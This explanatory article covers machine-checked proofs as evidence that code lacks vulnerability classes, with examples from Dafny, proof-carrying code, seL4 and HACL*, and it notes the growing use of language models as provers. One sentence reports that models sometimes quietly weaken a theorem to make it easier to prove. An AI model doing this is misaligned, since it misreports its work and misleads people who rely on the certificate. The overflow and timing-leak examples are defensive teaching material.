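# AI-written formal proofs as evidence that code lacks classes of vulnerabilities

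## What a machine-checked proof of security certifies

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a precise written specification. Few programmers have used it, because a proof about even a small program could take specialists months or years to write. Instead, they test and review their code and fix faults as users or attackers find them. A handful of critical systems got proofs anyway, because a machine can check every line of such a proof and nobody has to read it. Large language models can now write these proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company's model Claude produced them for 123 open-source libraries. The reason it gives for wanting them is that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences no longer suffice.

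People who want secure code mostly want it to have no bugs of certain kinds. Engineers group security bugs that share a common form into vulnerability classes, such as writes past the end of a buffer (a fixed-size block of memory). A certificate that code has no bug of a given class consists of a formal statement about one identified version of the code and a proof of that statement that anyone can re-check by machine. How strong the certificate is as evidence depends on what the statement covers and on assumptions that the proof doesn't establish.

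### One crash, or every input

One input is enough to confirm a bug. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how well this works when a language model searches for bugs. The team uses AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program so that it stops as soon as it accesses memory it should not. The model may report memory bugs that don't exist, so a report counts only if its input triggers one of these checks. The team had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

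Failing to find a flaw does not show that it is absent, as the same team's work on FFmpeg shows. Nearly every major service that handles video uses the FFmpeg library to decode it. Each frame of H.264 video consists of slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each block of pixels. The table's entries are 16 bits wide, the slice counter is 32 bits wide, and the entry 65,535 means that no slice owns the block yet. Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. One slice's number then equals the "no owner" mark, and the decoder writes outside its memory. The flaw goes back to a change in 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it a vulnerability. Researchers fuzzed FFmpeg for years, feeding it millions of generated files and watching for crashes, without finding the bug.

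Edsger Dijkstra said in 1972 that testing can show that bugs are present, never that they are absent. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra himself allowed an exception for a function with finitely many inputs, where trying them all amounts to a proof. Even an exhaustive run needs a specification to compare the outputs with, which is a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. *Proofs from Tests* says that such a run counts as a proof only if it comes with both a specification and a mathematical model of how the system works.

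Confirming a bug also requires a specification. No program should read or write memory outside its bounds, so one tool can check for violations of that rule in any program. Logic bugs have no such common rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a piece of software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment system that lets customers approve their own refunds does not crash. Until somebody writes down the rule against this, no tool can detect a violation and no proof can show that the system follows the rule.

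### A copy into sixteen bytes

A routine that copies n bytes into a 16-byte buffer, starting at a given offset, stays inside the buffer only if offset + n is at most 16. A programmer might write exactly that check. But if the machine does the arithmetic in 8 bits, values range from 0 to 255, and a sum past 255 wraps around, with 256 becoming 0. If an attacker asks for offset 250 and n = 10, the true sum is 260, but the machine computes 260 − 256 = 4 and the check passes. The routine then writes the first byte at index 250, past the buffer's last index of 15.

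The example uses toy numbers, but the same fault has occurred in real code. The oldest bug that Carlini and colleagues report, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, depended on wraparound in 32-bit packet numbers. An attacker could send a number roughly 2³¹ away from where it would be in genuine traffic. Two comparisons that can't both be true for genuine traffic were then both true, and the machine crashed.

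Here is a corrected version of the copying routine in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against its specification. `Add8` and `Sub8` are 8-bit addition and subtraction. A plain `+` in the specification means ordinary addition, with no wrapping.

```dafny
type u8 = x: int | 0 <= x < 256
function Add8(a: u8, b: u8): u8 { (a + b) % 256 }
function Sub8(a: u8, b: u8): u8 { (a - b) % 256 }

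method CopyInto(buf: array<u8>, src: array<u8>, offset: u8, n: u8)
  returns (ok: bool)
  requires buf.Length == 16 && n <= src.Length && buf != src
  modifies buf
  ensures ok <==> offset + n <= 16
  ensures ok ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> buf[offset + k] == src[k]
{
  if offset > 16 || n > Sub8(16, offset) { return false; }
  var i: u8 := 0;
  while i != n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> buf[offset + k] == src[k]
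    decreases n - i
  {
    buf[Add8(offset, i)] := src[i];
    i := Add8(i, 1);
  }
  return true;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition. Before the routine runs, the caller must guarantee that the buffer has 16 bytes, the source has at least n, and the two are different arrays. The `ensures` lines are postconditions. They state that the routine reports success exactly when the request fits, and that on success the n bytes are in the correct places in the buffer. Together these lines are the specification, and the proof shows only that the routine meets it. A routine that also filled the rest of the buffer with zeros would still meet this specification.

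Dafny turns code and specification into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true for the code to meet its specification. Every array access brings one along automatically: the index must lie inside the array. Now put the naive check back, so that the first line of the body reads `if Add8(offset, n) > 16 { return false; }`. For the write to `buf`, the heart of the obligation is then

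$$(\text{offset}+n) \bmod 256 \le 16 \;\text{ and }\; i < n \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; (\text{offset}+i) \bmod 256 < 16.$$

This is false. With offset = 250, n = 10 and i = 0, the left side holds because 4 ≤ 16, but the right side requires 250 < 16. A false statement has no proof, so Dafny reports an error at that line.

The corrected check avoids the overflow-prone sum by testing first whether offset is at most 16, and then whether n is at most 16 − offset, the space remaining. Without the test on offset, the subtraction could wrap. In 8 bits, 16 − 250 gives 22, so n = 10 would pass again.

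That leaves the loop. A verifier does not run the loop ten times or two hundred times. It considers a single pass from an arbitrary starting point, and about that starting point it may assume only what the programmer has declared in a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. With no invariant at all, i could be 200 while n is 10. The condition i ≠ n is true there, and the write goes astray. The invariant i ≤ n rules this out, and it takes three short arguments to use it:

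- It holds at the start, because i is 0.
- A pass preserves it. If i ≤ n and i ≠ n then i < n, so i + 1 ≤ n.
- It makes the write safe. From i < n and n ≤ 16 − offset it follows that offset + i < 16, which is also below 256, so the wrapping never comes into play.

This is mathematical induction, so it covers any number of passes. The other invariant, that the first i bytes are already in place, helps prove functional correctness, the property that a program computes what its specification requires. It isn't needed to prove memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. A copy routine that copies nothing is memory-safe but not functionally correct. The `decreases` line names a quantity that shrinks with every pass, which proves that the loop ends.

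Testing would also have caught the naive version at this size. There are 65,536 pairs of offset and n. The naive check accepts 4,352 of them, but only 153 of those are safe, so a tester who draws pairs at random hits an overflow about once in sixteen tries, and one who runs all 65,536 is certain to find it. With 32-bit numbers the same mistake shows up in about one random pair in 250 million, and with 64-bit numbers in about one in 10¹⁸. Real fuzzers favour extreme values and would do better than random testing, but they could never test all 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers. The proof's three arguments above, however, still hold unchanged when 256 is replaced by 2⁶⁴ throughout.

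### Hard to find, easy to check

Someone had to come up with the invariant i ≤ n. It is obvious in a loop this small, but finding an invariant in a video decoder may take a week, and no general method for doing so exists. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that David Hilbert hoped in the 1920s for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement follows from the axioms, and that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the following decade that there is none. No program can therefore prove every provable fact about software and also reliably report when a statement has no proof. Proofs have to be found by search, guided by guesswork and experience.

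A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker compares every step with the rule it cites, so reviewers don't need to do this work themselves, and it would be too tedious for them anyway. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) examines the full proof behind a short program that replaces the last element of one list with the contents of another. The proof runs to 10,003 lines, and about 82% of it is reasoning at the level of "this quantity equals itself".

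It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof. A checker applies the same test to a professor's proof as to one that a language model produced on its fortieth attempt. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses of language models because if the model hallucinates, the checker rejects the result and the model has to try again. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes using Claude this way on a proof about a compiler. The model wrote a piece, compiled it, read the error messages and revised, sometimes for hours unsupervised.

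The argument covers the proof but not the statement of the theorem. The same author warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem without saying so to make it easier to prove, and a checker will accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem. Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore has to specify the statement themselves, or at least read it.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of accepting a proof from an untrusted source is about thirty years old. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) addressed a practical problem. Applications run faster if they can place some of their own code in the kernel, the operating system's privileged core, but bad code there can wreck the whole system. The kernel could check each memory access, which is slow, or accept only code signed by a trusted party, which doesn't protect against that party's mistakes. Necula and Lee instead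 required the supplier to attach a proof to the code. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) then worked out the theory and added a second application.

The recipient first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that computes, from any program, a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program is safe. It also contains the axioms that a proof may use and a precondition that describes how the kernel will call the code. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction. At a return, the statement is the postcondition. At a load from memory, it becomes "this address is readable, and the statement for the rest of the program holds with the loaded value filled in". At a branch, it splits into two parts, one for each direction the program might take. Dafny uses the same kind of calculation to produce its obligations for the copying routine.

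The supplier proves the resulting statement and ships the proof with the machine code. The recipient recomputes the statement from the code it received and checks the proof against that statement. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the recomputed statement will usually differ and the proof will not fit it. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. The scheme uses no signatures, and the recipient need not know who the supplier is.

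Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic for an application. The system checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter with no further checks. Necula reports that the filters were ten times faster than equivalent ones written for the then-standard interpreter. He also says that a naive implementation of the proof checker's rules takes a couple of pages of code.

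The packet filters contained no loops, so their proofs were easy to generate automatically. For a hand-written assembly routine that sums a list, Necula had to supply an invariant, and the paper names invariants as the main difficulty in certifying programs generally. Necula doubted that proving programs directly would scale to realistic sizes, and hoped instead for compilers that would emit a proof alongside the code. Proof checking therefore worked in the 1990s, but the scheme lacked an easy way to produce proofs, which language models have begun to provide. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes nearly the same arrangement under the name "proof oracle", a fixed checker that accepts a program only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification.

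Necula's central theorem states that a program with a valid proof, started in a state that satisfies the precondition, reads only from valid memory and, *if it terminates*, ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition. A memory-safe program that loops forever can therefore pass, which would be a serious failure in a kernel filter. Dafny proves termination separately, using the `decreases` line.

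### Solvers and proof kernels

Present-day tools come in two main kinds, which differ in how they find proofs and in how much the user has to trust.

Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and F* send their obligations to an SMT solver (an automatic logic solver), usually Z3. The solver searches for values that would make an obligation false. If it can show that none exist, the obligation holds. If it finds some, such as offset = 250 and n = 10, they may point the programmer to a bug. Quite often the solver runs out of time before doing either, and the programmer has to help. Xie and Wang divide a Verus program into executable code, specifications and proof hints, which help the solver when it gets stuck. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that writing these hints takes a knowledge of logic that most developers have never had reason to learn.

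Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, systems for writing detailed proofs and checking them. The bounds obligation for the copying routine looks like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem in_bounds (offset n i : Nat)
    (h1 : offset ≤ 16) (h2 : n ≤ 16 - offset) (h3 : i < n) :
    (offset + i) % 256 < 16 := by omega
```

The word `omega` calls an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic, so there is automation here too. But `omega` must write out a complete proof, which a small component called the proof kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) then checks. Every theorem must pass through the kernel, so the likely result of a bug in `omega` is a rejected proof, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. In a verifier like Dafny, a bug in the solver, or in the translation from program to formulas, can let a false obligation pass. Z3 can also write out its reasoning,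 which is where the 10,003 lines came from, but in everyday use people accept its answer without checking that reasoning.

The extra assurance has required a great deal of labour. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* ranks tools like Lean as the most powerful and trustworthy in the field, but adds that even experts find writing proofs in them slow and error-prone. According to the Dafny article, the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq, are eight times as long as the compiler. This labour pushed many projects towards solvers. If a language model writes the proofs, the labour matters less, and tools like Lean start to look like the better choice because they depend on less trusted code.

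### The trusted base

A certificate always depends on things it does not prove, however small the kernel. These are usually called the trusted base, and all of them must be correct for the certificate's guarantee to hold.

The Lean theorem above contains a good example. Lean still accepts the theorem without the hypothesis `h1`, that offset is at most 16. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 16 − 250 is 0, and no n above 0 satisfies `h2`. On the 8-bit machine, 16 − 250 is 22. A programmer who relied on the shorter theorem and removed the test on offset would introduce a buffer overflow. The proof would still be valid, but its machine model, the formal description of how the hardware computes, differs from the hardware in one operation, subtraction.

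Necula and Lee were careful to define the processor's addition as wrapping at 2⁶⁴. They deliberately left pipelines, caches, timing and interrupts out of their model, because a complete description of the chip would have been too complex for anyone to trust. That was reasonable for packet filters, but it means that no proof in their system can rule out an attack that recovers a secret from how long a computation takes. In general, which vulnerability classes a certificate can cover depends partly on the model.

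The precondition is part of the trusted base whenever the calling code has no proof of its own. `CopyInto` requires the source to hold at least n bytes, and Dafny enforces this only on callers written in Dafny. If a C caller passes a 4-byte source and n = 10, the routine reads six bytes past the end of the source. The proof is still valid, because it covers only calls that meet the precondition.

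*So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) distinguishes whether a program matches its specification from whether the specification is the one people wanted. It argues that a better programming language can do little about the second question, because the answer depends on the world outside the program.

Finally, the verified program depends on other software to run. A compiler translates it, unless the proof is about the machine code directly, as Necula's was. The program often also relies on a runtime, a support library that manages memory and handles input. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the program's proof did not cover.

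## seL4: an operating system kernel proved by hand

Necula and Lee could show that a packet filter was safe to run inside a kernel, but nobody had proved the kernel itself correct. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed to be the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. They wrote the proof by hand and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) later described the whole project, including security theorems and a check of the compiled code.

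seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only the most basic services in privileged mode: memory protection, threads, message passing and access control. Device drivers run as ordinary programs. That leaves about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, few enough to attempt a proof.

Even a small microkernel is hard to verify because its parts depend heavily on one another, so the team designed seL4 to make the proof easier. The verified kernel runs on one processor core with interrupts mostly switched off, and it checks for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points. The team therefore rarely had to reason about other code running in the middle of an operation. The C code contains no `goto` statements, makes no calls through function pointers and never takes the address of a local variable.

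### From specification to C

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes the effect of each system call (a program's request to the kernel) but not how the kernel achieves it. Its scheduler, the part that chooses which thread runs next, may pick any ready thread or the idle thread. The executable model adds algorithms and data structures. Its scheduler goes through one queue per priority, from the highest down, and takes the first ready thread. The team wrote this model in Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand from the model for speed. A second tool translated the C into Isabelle, using a formal model of what C statements do to memory.

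A detailed description *refines* an abstract one if everything it can do is something the abstract one allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation R between the states s of the detailed description and the abstract states σ that they represent. They then proved, for every possible step from s to s′, that

$$R(\sigma, s)\;\text{ and }\; s \to s' \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{there is a } \sigma' \text{ with } \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma', s').$$

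For every step the detailed version takes, the abstract version has a matching step, after which the two states still correspond. By induction, they correspond for as long as the system runs. If the executable scheduler could pick a blocked thread, the abstract specification would have no matching step and the proof would fail. But a scheduler that always picked the *lowest*-priority ready thread would pass, because the abstract specification sets no scheduling policy.

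The refinement from abstract specification to executable model excludes design errors. Most of those it found were missing checks on input from user programs, side effects that broke an invariant partway through an operation, or overly strong assumptions about what was true at that point. The refinement from executable model to C excludes coding errors, such as null pointer accesses. Together, the two refinements show that the C code refines the abstract specification. The proof assumes that user programs may change anything they have access to, in any way, so it also covers malicious programs. Under the proof's assumptions, no system call can crash the kernel, overflow one of its buffers or make it loop forever.

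### Reusing memory safely

The team proved more than 150 invariants, which here are statements about the kernel's data that hold before and after every system call. Proving them took 80% of the effort in the first refinement.

One group of invariants rules out a well-known vulnerability class, in which a program reuses memory while something still points to its old contents. In seL4, a program needs a capability, a token of authority that the kernel keeps for it, to use any kernel object. The kernel records in a tree which capability derives from which. Before it reuses a block of memory, it can check whether the block's own capability has any children in the tree. If it has none, reuse is safe. The argument, slightly simplified, supposes that some object x outside the block still refers to an object y inside it:

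- References come in pairs, so y also refers to x.
- Any object that refers to another has a capability pointing to it somewhere, so y has one.
- A capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's capability, which therefore has a child.

This contradicts the result of the check. The check is one quick comparison, but it is sound only because every kernel operation preserves all three facts, which the team also had to prove.

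### Effort and defects

The correctness proof took about 20 person-years and filled 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries and generated proofs. Nearly half of the effort went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The table shows Klein and colleagues' 2014 estimates for this proof and the later theorems.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
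| Proof tools, libraries and language framework | 9 |
| Abstract specification and executable model | 0.5 |
| Refinement from specification to executable model | 8 |
| Refinement from executable model to C | 3 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof, with the changes it required | 3.4 |
| Check from C to compiled binary | 2 |

In 2009 Klein and colleagues expected that a similar proof for another kernel would take 6 person-years with the tools in place.

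Before the proof about the C code started in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and engineers had begun porting it to Intel's x86 processors. This work uncovered 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144. The comparison somewhat favors proof, because the 16 came from ordinary use and porting, not a dedicated search for bugs. The 144 were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification and changes that programmers had made in one place but not another, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None came from a flawed algorithm, because the first refinement had already dealt with those. That refinement had led to about 500 changes in the specification and the executable model, roughly half of them bug fixes.

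The team later proved that a hand-optimised route for passing messages was correct, and in doing so found a few more defects that occurred only in rare cases. The checks added as a result raised the time to pass a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, and further optimisation reduced it to 227.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness means that the code follows its specification, but it's hard to tell from the specification whether one program can access another's data. The team addressed that question with separate proofs about the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the code, and relied on refinement to extend the results to the C code.

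The theorems start from a policy that lists what authority each component has over the others. Integrity means a component can change only what the policy allows. A second theorem, authority confinement, shows that no component can gain more authority than the policy grants. The two proofs took 7.4 person-months in total.

Confidentiality is harder to state, because a single run doesn't show what information has reached a program. Klein and colleagues therefore compare two runs. They take two system states that differ only in data that must not reach program A, and advance each by one step. If A's own part of the system then differs between the two states, information has leaked.

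Refinement does not automatically preserve this property. Suppose a specification lets the kernel set A's variable to either 0 or 1, and the code sets it according to B's secret bit. Both values are allowed, so the code refines the specification, but A can read the secret. To prevent this, the team removed from the specification every choice whose outcome a program could observe, and then repaired the correctness proofs. They also gave the kernel a scheduler that switches between groups of programs on a fixed timetable, so no group can signal to another by influencing which runs next. The theorem holds only for systems that disable all interrupts except the timer's and prevent groups from destroying resources they share.

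These results apply to particular processors and configurations, and each new processor or configuration needs more proof work. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends seL4's proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. In June it finished the first functional correctness proof of the seL4 version for mixed-criticality systems, which run critical and less critical software side by side. That proof covers only RISC-V processors so far.

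### From C to the compiled binary

The 2009 proof covered the kernel's C code but assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. The team later replaced that assumption with a check of the compiler's output. One tool turns the kernel's machine code into logical functions, using a formal model of the Arm processor. Another converts these functions and the C code into the same kind of graph. SMT solvers then try to prove, function by function, that the machine code refines the C.

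At a moderate level of compiler optimisation, the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly. At the higher level that seL4 normally used, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions in 2014. The check found no compiler bugs. It relies on solvers and a separate tool, so its result isn't a single theorem checked by Isabelle's proof kernel. A bug in the tool would matter only if it hid a real mismatch in seL4, and assuming that this hasn't happened is much weaker than assuming that the compiler is correct.

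### What the proof assumes about the machine

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains to trust:

- about 340 lines of Arm assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the kernel into its initial state;
- the hardware, and the kernel's handling of caches and address translation;
- an informal argument that the proof covers every way in which address translation could affect the kernel's own memory accesses;
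- devices with direct memory access (DMA), which can write to memory without going through the processor's protection.

A faulty driver for a DMA device could make the device overwrite the kernel, so the proof applies to a system with such devices only if their drivers are also verified. Meier and Liu (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, argue that the proof's assumptions about hardware don't match reality, because a modern chip is a distributed system of components running untrustworthy firmware.

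The confidentiality proof also assumes that its hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. This is false, according to seL4's own page, because the model leaves out timing. Klein and colleagues had warned in 2014 that their models did not represent time and included almost nothing about caches.

In January 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks on processors that run ahead of the program by predicting what comes next. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it touched stays in the cache, where it loads faster. An attacker who times memory accesses can work out what that data was. Meltdown let ordinary programs read kernel memory on affected chips. One form of Spectre defeats even a correct bounds check, because the processor may predict that the check will pass and read past the end of the buffer before the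 check finishes. A proof that the check works remains valid, but secrets can still leak because the proof's machine model doesn't include that out-of-bounds read.

Verified cryptographic code guards against a narrower set of timing leaks by restricting how it uses secrets. For kernels, researchers are working on time protection, a counterpart to the memory protection that operating systems already provide. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) treats time protection as a subject for further proofs about seL4.

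### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

The US military research agency DARPA tested software of this kind against hired attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the attackers could take over the original vehicles remotely. Researchers then used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on a small quadcopter and divided its mission computer into partitions, after which the attackers could no longer break in.

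The researchers next applied the approach to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can also fly with pilots. The helicopter flew with seL4 on its mission computer in July 2015, according to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. The quadcopter, which had previously flown with a different operating system, received an seL4 mission board a month later.

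The red team spent six weeks attacking the modified helicopter without success. DARPA then gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera, but the team could not break out of it, even in a repeat of the test with two pilots on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the in-flight attack, through rogue camera software and an infected USB stick, compromised some subsystems but not the safe operation of the aircraft.

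These trials don't isolate seL4's contribution, because the researchers changed much else at the same time. The camera test is the most informative because it matches the situation the integrity theorem covers, in which hostile code already runs in one component and tries to affect the others.

### Language models on seL4's proofs

seL4's proofs have since become a benchmark for AI. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems that they had held back. It proved 341 of them, or 51.67%, with up to 256 attempts each, and 37.12% with five attempts. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. The new model proved 72% of the theorems in one file about kernel objects, 43% in the confidentiality proof and 28% in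 the refinement to C.

These theorems were easier to prove than one might assume from the figures. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, so it didn't have to find them among thousands. The 341 successful proofs also contain only 670 steps, about two each.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems by combining a model with a search. The model proposes single proof steps, and Isabelle tries each one. Other tools discard any resulting goal that has a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising of the rest. If the search gets stuck, Isabelle's automatic provers try to finish the proof. He, Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro a theorem that people had proved in three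 steps. Both failed, even after several rounds of error messages, and cited lemmas that don't exist. Both models date from 2025, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

Both benchmarks start from theorems that people had already stated. The seL4 team also had to work out which invariants the kernel needed, and to revise them when the kernel changed. Adding one simple system call took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Adding single-use capabilities for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year.

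AI agents have done this kind of maintenance on another kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled binary of xv6, a small teaching system. Any change to the source can alter instructions and addresses throughout the binary. After each change, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours, and the tools it built to speed up the repairs mostly dealt with addresses and offsets that had moved. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 was a harder kind of change, because it made existing invariants false and the team had to find new ones.

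## HACL* and SymCrypt: verified cryptography before and after AI provers

The seL4 team had to write its own account of what a kernel should do, but programmers who implement cryptography start from a published standard, which is usually precise enough to turn into a formal specification. The code is also short, and small mistakes in it can expose keys, so cryptography was an obvious target for proofs. *HACL∗* (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) presented a library verified with F* and the solver Z3. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, most of them written by AI agents. The two projects make a good comparison of verification before and after AI provers, although the programming language and the proof system also changed.

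OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, had announced 11 vulnerabilities in its core algorithms between the start of 2016 and the HACL* paper. Six were memory errors, three were timing leaks and two were arithmetic mistakes. HACL* offers a guarantee against each kind:

- Memory safety.
- Functional correctness, with the published standard as the specification.
- Secret independence: the branches a program takes and the memory addresses it uses do not depend on secrets.

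None of this shows that the standard itself is strong, and even a perfect implementation of a weak algorithm is weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts how US agencies announced in December 2026 that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography.

### How verified F* becomes C

Poly1305 is an algorithm that computes a short tag for a message, so that the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered it. It works with numbers modulo $p = 2^{130} - 5$. Addition takes one line in the F* specification: add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by p. But a processor register holds only 64 bits, so fast code splits each number into three words, called limbs:

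$$\text{eval}(a) = (a_0 + 2^{44} a_1 + 2^{88} a_2) \bmod p.$$

A limb normally uses only 42 or 44 of its 64 bits. The code can therefore add two numbers limb by limb and leave the carrying for later. To prove this correct, F* has to show that

$$\text{eval}(a_0 + b_0,\; a_1 + b_1,\; a_2 + b_2) = (\text{eval}(a) + \text{eval}(b)) \bmod p,$$

which holds as long as no limb overflows. That condition becomes a precondition of the routine, so if a programmer postpones carrying for too long, some caller's proof fails.

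Carry mistakes were the most common correctness flaw in OpenSSL's cryptographic code. They are hard to find by testing because very few inputs trigger them. In 2014 the cryptographer Adam Langley reported that his widely used code for Curve25519, a method for agreeing on a shared key, skipped a necessary reduction. He tried to prove such code correct with the tools of the time and gave up when he could not verify even modular addition. The HACL* team proved an implementation of the whole algorithm correct. The proof also showed that some carries in Langley's code were unnecessary, and removing them made the HACL* version about 2.2% faster.

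Programmers write the implementation in Low*, a subset of F* that corresponds closely to C. Once F* has verified the implementation, a compiler called KreMLin (later KaRaMeL) deletes the proofs and prints readable C. Researchers proved on paper that this translation preserves all three guarantees, but KreMLin itself has no machine-checked proof. Users can then compile the C with CompCert, which is verified, or with GCC, which produces faster code but is unverified.

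The specification needs checking too. For the hash function SHA-256, the team condensed a 25-page standard into about 70 lines that a reviewer can compare with the original. F* specifications can be run, so the team also tested them on published inputs with known results. They noticed that the usual tests omit some message lengths, such as 55 bytes, so padding mistakes at those lengths could go unnoticed.

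### Secret independence

Suppose a server has computed the correct 16-byte tag for a message and compares it with the tag that an attacker sent:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
  if (tag[i] != guess[i]) return 0;
```

The loop stops at the first wrong byte, so it runs slightly longer if more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 256 tries to find the first byte, then at most 256 for the next. The whole tag takes at most 4,096 tries, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible tags. Here is a version without the leak, in which `diff` starts at zero:

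```c
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
  diff |= tag[i] ^ guess[i];
```

The operator `^` gives zero only if the two bytes are equal, and `|=` records in `diff` every bit where a pair differs, so `diff` ends at zero exactly when the tags match. The loop always makes 16 passes and reads the same addresses in the same order.

For a precise definition, let T(p, s) be the sequence of branches taken and memory addresses accessed when a program runs on public input p and secret input s. The program is secret independent if

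$$T(p, s) = T(p, s') \quad \text{for all } p,\, s,\, s'.$$

Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, this compares two runs that differ only in what the attacker must not learn.

HACL* enforces the property by giving secret integers their own type. Code cannot branch on them, use them as array positions or convert them into ordinary integers, so F* would reject the early-exit loop above. Comparing two secrets produces a mask, all ones or all zeros, which the code can use in further arithmetic. The secret type also lacks division and remainder, because on most processors their running time depends on the numbers involved. In the conference talk *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan gives the example of KyberSlash, a leak through the timing of divisions in several implementations of the key-agreement method Kyber. Researchers found it while verifying their own Rust version.

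Several leaks remain possible. The definition does not cover power consumption, or variable-time instructions other than division, such as multiplication on some Arm and older Intel processors. It covers only the branches that the program actually takes, so it does not rule out Spectre. A C compiler may also introduce branches when it compiles branch-free source code. HACL* treats array positions and lengths as public, so it cannot verify code that looks up table entries at secret positions, as some AES implementations do.

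### The effort behind HACL*, and its users

The 2017 library had 801 lines of specification and 22,926 lines of Low* code and proofs, from which KreMLin generated 7,225 lines of C. Zinzindohoué and colleagues estimate that each simple algorithm, such as SHA-2 or the cipher ChaCha20, took about one person-week. Poly1305 and the elliptic-curve algorithms, which need arithmetic on large numbers, took several person-months. The C code was about as fast as the best unverified C, but the fastest hand-optimised assembly was up to 5.7 times faster.

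Mozilla announced in September 2017 that it was bringing HACL* components into NSS, the security engine of Firefox, and believed this made Firefox the first major browser with formally verified cryptography. A related library, EverCrypt, combines HACL* with verified assembly code and picks the fastest version for each processor. Microsoft's project page *HACL* lists Linux, Firefox and the Tezos blockchain among the users of EverCrypt code. By 2026 HACL* had grown to 245,000 lines of F*, which generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

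According to Ho and colleagues, engineers distrust code generated by a research tool because they fear they won't be able to maintain it. Many adopters of EverCrypt kept their own unverified code for choosing between implementations. The SymCrypt project therefore verifies code that software engineers write in an ordinary programming language.

### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

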